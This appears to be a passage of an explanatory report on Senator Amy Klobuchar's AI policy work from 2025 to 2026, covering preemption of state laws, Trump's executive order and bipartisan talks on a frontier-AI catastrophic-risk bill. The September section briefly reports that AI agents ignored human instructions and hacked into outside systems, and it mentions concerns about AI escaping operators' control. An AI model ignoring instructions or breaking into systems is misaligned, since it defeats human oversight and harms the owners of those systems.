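In January 2026 Klobuchar, Cantwell and Edward Markey of Massachusetts raised more specific concerns about toys in a letter to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees toy safety. The letter, published by Klobuchar's Senate office, said companies were selling toys with built-in chatbots for children "as young as infants". The senators cited a test in which toys discussed sexually explicit topics or helped children find matches and knives. They also warned that toys could collect sensitive information even when they appeared to be off.

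They wanted manufacturers to have to reduce these risks before marketing the toys to young children. They also asked the commission how many AI toys were on sale, what independent testing the toys went through, and whether it needed more power from Congress. The letter had no legal force. Toys are well suited to rules that apply before sale, because a regulator already exists and few people would defend trying out unproven AI products on young children.

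### The moratorium on state AI laws

With so few federal rules, most binding protection came from the states. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their tax-and-spending bill. Such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions directly affect the budget. The Texas Tribune reported that Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state could draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years. Cantwell warned that a loophole also put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk.

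Cruz then negotiated a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have lasted five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. Blackburn said the states had passed laws, but "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

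Opposition to the provision was less widespread than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, but he still wanted to stop state rules he considered excessive. Later that year, supporters tried to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill and failed again.

### Trump's executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws within 90 days and withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. It also told White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws.

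The order could not preempt state laws by itself because, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) explains, only Congress can pass a law that does so. The order relied instead on lawsuits and funding conditions, which could still discourage a state that needed the broadband money or did not want to fight the Justice Department. It required the draft bill to leave state child-safety laws alone but made no such exception for the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

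### Klobuchar's condition for preemption

Klobuchar's op-ed appeared on 9 December, two days before the signing, when she had seen only a leaked draft and Trump's promise of "One Rulebook". She argued that AI was already harming people and that federal law covered very little of the harm. She wrote that even the Take It Down Act "doesn’t scratch the surface" of the wider risks. Congress had held serious bipartisan meetings about broader rules but had not passed any. Republican and Democratic states had filled some of the gap. Tennessee, for example, gave artists control over AI copies of their voices and likenesses, and Utah required some companies to disclose when people were dealing with AI. If Washington canceled such laws before replacing them, people would lose those protections.

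Klobuchar did not object to preemption in principle, but she wanted "strong, enforceable federal standards" first. Once Congress had passed them, she wrote, it should decide "whether to pre-empt state laws or allow them to go further". She also told technology companies that if they disliked a patchwork of state laws, they should help Congress pass a national law.

The industry replied that differing state laws are expensive to follow and slow the country down in its race with China. At the May hearing, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that a patchwork would "cause friction" for companies trying to build. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending nationwide (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He also complained that California and New York could in effect set the rules for everyone, because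 national companies would have to follow the strictest ones. The cost falls hardest on small firms. Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, wrote that even a simple change to a privacy policy may cost a startup more than $6,000 in legal fees.

Klobuchar answered with a joke about companies that say they are close to superintelligence but cannot "manage to comply with a handful of state laws". Her argument applies to OpenAI or Google, but not to a startup with ten employees. "Handful" was also too low, since LexisNexis (2025) reported that 40 states had enacted AI measures that year. She had already conceded part of the industry's point in July, when she agreed that the patchwork of state privacy laws was "a problem".

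Still, the industry's numbers overstate the burden. Most bills never become law, and many state AI laws cover one narrow subject, such as political deepfakes, and most AI companies can largely ignore them. States also copy each other. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) reported that New York had already replicated California's law on catastrophic risks from AI. Thierer's two complaints are also in tension. If all companies follow California's rules, they face one demanding standard rather than 50, and the dispute is about who writes that standard.

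In July Klobuchar recalled that companies had lobbied against a federal privacy law and later complained about the state laws that filled the gap. That is a good reason to doubt that they would help write strong AI rules once a moratorium had removed the pressure of state laws. But the history of privacy law also weakens her case, because more than 20 states had passed privacy laws by then and Congress still had not. State laws may give companies a reason to negotiate, but that had not been enough to produce a national law.

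Klobuchar had the better argument against a moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for years without putting anything in place of their laws. Her condition is less useful for judging a federal bill, because she did not say how strong the standards had to be. Nearly all senators could accept her wording and still disagree about whether a particular bill met it.

The White House renewed its call for preemption in March 2026. Schatz and Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded with a bill to repeal the executive order, but Klobuchar was not among the co-sponsors named in *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, published by Murphy's Senate office. She did co-sponsor one bill with limited preemption, the 2026 version of NO FAKES. According to S&P Global, it would override future state laws on digital replicas but keep existing ones.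 Tennessee could keep its law, but states could not pass new laws to address new kinds of voice copying, even though Klobuchar had written in her op-ed that Congress should encourage states to act first.

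## July to December 2026: talks on a bill against catastrophic risk

By the summer of 2026, Klobuchar was working with Thune and Cruz to write a federal bill that, according to Senate aides, would itself override some state AI laws. The bill dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. AIRIA mostly didn't cover such risks because it classified AI systems by their use.

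On 30 July, Klobuchar told a hearing on communication networks that she and Thune would advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess, as Whitford reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (2026). But Cruz, whose committee would have to approve the bill, canceled a markup scheduled before the recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

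### Why September was different

In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, partly because people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide on 14 September. AI agents had also reportedly ignored human instructions and hacked into outside systems.

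Klobuchar told Semafor that she was working on "commonsense guardrails" and that "it's clear we need to act now and not wait". In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) cited sources who called the bill the only viable option before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending comments on the draft to Senate staff. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" before it adjourned.

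The resignation drew a lot of attention but gave Congress little evidence of how likely a catastrophe was. The hacking incidents were better evidence because they had already happened, but they were a different problem from the "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" that Cruz said on X the bill would address. A rule against helping a terrorist make a weapon would not necessarily stop an AI agent from breaking into a computer system on its own. The aides who described the draft to reporters gave weapons as examples, and it is unclear whether the draft also covered AI systems that escape their operators' control.

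### What the draft reportedly contained

The senators did not publish the draft. Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters while the terms were still under negotiation.

In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported that two Senate aides said the bill would create a duty of care for AI developers. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The duty would apply only to the most advanced models, such as those from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The radio station KFGO reported in *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) that developers would also have to assess and report serious risks.

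The senators were considering a way to check whether AI developers were taking reasonable care before anyone was harmed, whereas courts usually decide this after an injury. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that, under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A flexible standard makes some sense for a technology that changes every few months, but it could also let a company defend weak precautions by pointing out that its competitors did no better.

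The government would also be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, according to one of the aides and another person familiar with the talks. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If a company could publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) during the lawsuit, a later ruling against it would have little effect, because people would already have copies.

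Klobuchar publicly supported only part of this. She told Reuters in a statement that she wanted "government oversight of the greatest risks posed by AI models", including a requirement that developers work with government experts to verify and test the models. In the remarks that Reuters and Semafor quoted, she did not mention the duty of care, the power to block releases or preemption. She may have supported all three, but the aides' descriptions do not establish that.

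Even her public statement went further than AIRIA, the earlier Thune–Klobuchar bill. Aides told Roll Call that the new draft built on that bill (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). But AIRIA relied on companies to certify their own systems and barred the Commerce Department from using a company's reports to stop a release. The reported draft would have reversed both provisions for the most capable models. It still fell short of licensing, since a company could apparently release a model unless the government intervened.

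The talks were also a considerable change for Cruz, who had attacked audits and risk assessments in May 2025. He may have seen weapons as a narrow exception, like the intimate images covered by the Take It Down Act.

### Preemption and the promise of strong standards

The two Senate aides said the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One gave the example of someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. The draft was much narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. State laws on political deepfakes, copied voices or biased hiring tools would probably have survived, but California's law on catastrophic AI risks and New York's version of it could have been blocked.

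In her December 2025 op-ed, Klobuchar called on Congress to pass strong, enforceable federal standards first and then decide whether to override state laws. The draft would have set federal standards and overridden state laws in one bill. That is a reasonable compromise if the federal duties take effect before the state laws lapse. Otherwise, people could lose working state protections while the Commerce Department was still hiring auditors and deciding what "reasonable" meant. It is unclear from the aides' accounts which would have happened first.

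People outside the talks also could not properly judge whether the standards were "strong". A power to block releases is about as strong as AI regulation gets on paper, but it would depend on a commerce secretary willing to use it under a president who opposed new AI rules. State attorneys general could have acted independently of the White House, but preemption would have stopped them from doing so for these risks. The draft met the "enforceable" part of Klobuchar's condition better than the "first" part.

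Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was openly skeptical. Roll Call reported that she had given feedback earlier but was not part of the negotiations in mid-September. She opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable serious cyberattacks or help with biological or nuclear weapons. Stan said the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar's phrase "government experts" could have meant either the national laboratories or the Commerce Department's own AI researchers.

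### Those who wanted more

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter with their minimum demands for any AI framework. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, which had criticized self-certification in AIRIA. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory safety standards. They also wanted mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models, including before companies use them internally, and a federal law that set a minimum, so that states could add stricter rules.

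The reported draft clearly failed the last demand, to cover internal use. That demand was a good one, because a model that can hack into other systems may be dangerous before any customer has access to it. The draft partly met the other two. A duty of care is binding, but the government would not necessarily write detailed standards, and companies might define reasonable care through their own habits. Government auditors would be independent of the companies, but Reuters described a power to send them, which is weaker than a requirement to test every frontier model.

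Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wanted to go much further. Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

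Sanders and Klobuchar disagreed about what a government test can accomplish. Her approach assumes that experts can identify a dangerous model and that the developer can then fix it or hold it back. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, no precaution would satisfy a duty of care, and a ban would make more sense. But a ban is also harder to define and enforce, especially abroad, and it had no chance with the Republicans who controlled Congress, while a majority leader and a committee chair were taking part in Klobuchar's talks.

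### Those who wanted less

President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Rozen thought these remarks suggested that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules, so supporters would probably have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Existing law can punish a person who uses AI to commit a crime, but with a biological weapon, prevention matters far more than prosecution.

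Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said the companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, which is a good reason for a common rule. Johnson also warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. That is an argument against Sanders's bill, since the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft contained no moratorium in any published account.

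Thune told reporters on 14 September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". A day later, he called the bill the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not see a solution that would get a vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, disputed Trump's "hoax" label but wanted industry to lead.

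Other senators were promoting narrower bills. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Kennedy, who had favored small steps in 2023, proposed a "kill switch" that companies would control. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that he thought an AI bill was impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

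### The talks stall

The senators had little time from the start, because the House planned only one week of work before the 3 November election and the Senate planned three. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the parties already differed over how far the bill should go.

On 29 September, Semafor reported that the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the Commerce Committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement yet, so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", and that he was "frustrated by that".

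By his account, the immediate obstacle was disagreement between the two parties. Republicans had enough seats to move a bill through committee without Democrats, but it would have needed 60 votes on the Senate floor. Cantwell's objections therefore mattered even though she was outside the talks. In early October she released her own framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trump's opposition must also have made a compromise less attractive, since senators had little reason to take a difficult vote on a bill he was likely to veto.

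### Klobuchar's election as governor

On 3 November, Minnesota voters elected Klobuchar governor with about 55 percent of the vote. Her Republican opponent, state House speaker Lisa Demuth, received about 42 percent (Skinner, 2026, *Amy Klobuchar exits Senate*). Klobuchar takes office on 4 January 2027, a day after the current Congress ends, so she can remain a senator for the whole lame-duck session but cannot reintroduce the bill in the next Congress if it fails.

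When a Minnesota Senate seat becomes vacant, the governor appoints a temporary senator, so the outgoing governor, Tim Walz, can choose Klobuchar's replacement if she resigns before her inauguration, and she can choose if she waits (MPR News, *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?*, 2026). On 4 November she avoided questions about when she would resign and who would succeed her, saying she would be "very careful in that decision" (MPR News, *Klobuchar holds first press conference as governor-elect*, 2026). But she has indicated that she will make the appointment herself (CBS News, *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor*, 2026). In November 2027, voters will elect someone to serve the rest of her term, which runs until January 2031.

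An appointee could support the same AI bill but would not inherit Klobuchar's working relationship with Thune. Thune and Cruz are also losing influence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts that Democrats will take over Congress in January. Thune would then no longer control the Senate floor, and Cantwell would be the obvious candidate to replace Cruz as Commerce chair. A new version of the bill would probably be tougher and leave more room for state laws.

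### The bills of December

Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had apparently not introduced their bill by early December. It was not among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December. Those were the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican; the MONITOR Act, from the California Democratic senator Adam Schiff; and a revised FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democratic representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a new AI regulator within the Commerce Department.

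| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, as reported in September | Government auditors, when the commerce secretary sends them | Government could block a model; company could go to court | Would override those on certain risks |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside companies | Commerce secretary could block a model | Stronger state laws would remain |
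| MONITOR | Independent organizations | Developer would need approval before release | Stronger state laws would remain |
| FRONTIER | Independent organizations | Government could block a dangerous model | Stronger state laws would remain |

MONITOR is a licensing bill, the kind that Thune's office rejected in 2023 and Altman called "disastrous" in 2025. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI goes furthest beyond the September draft. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency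 orders almost immediately.

A compromise over state laws may be hard to reach, as Trahan's bill shows. Her original version, written with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The revised version does not preempt stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it, though the two are still talking. By contrast, the Senate draft in September had powerful Republican negotiators, but many Democrats and safety groups disliked its preemption of state laws.

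The White House had also moved toward oversight, at least in practice. Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR's requirement for approval would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This weakens Trump's September claim that AI needed no guardrails beyond a strong president. It also strengthens the case for a statute, because a later administration can drop an informal system, and companies are less certain how to challenge decisions made under it.

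### AI rules in Minnesota

As governor, Klobuchar will be able to propose and sign the kind of state AI laws she defended in her op-ed. Her party is set to control both chambers of the Legislature. But she does not appear to have said since the election which AI rules she wants in Minnesota. The front page of the Klobuchar–Schierer Transition's website, *Moving Minnesota Forward* (2026), emphasizes state government, economic growth and the cost of living, and does not mention AI.

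Klobuchar made at least 140 promises during the campaign, according to *Amy Klobuchar has a long list of campaign promises* (MPR News, 2026). One was to bar local governments from signing non-disclosure agreements with technology companies about proposed data centers. The ban would help residents learn what a company plans to build near them and fits her long-standing interest in transparency, but it would not regulate the AI models that run in the data centers. If she signs a state law on catastrophic risk, a federal bill like the one she was negotiating in September could stop Minnesota from enforcing it.
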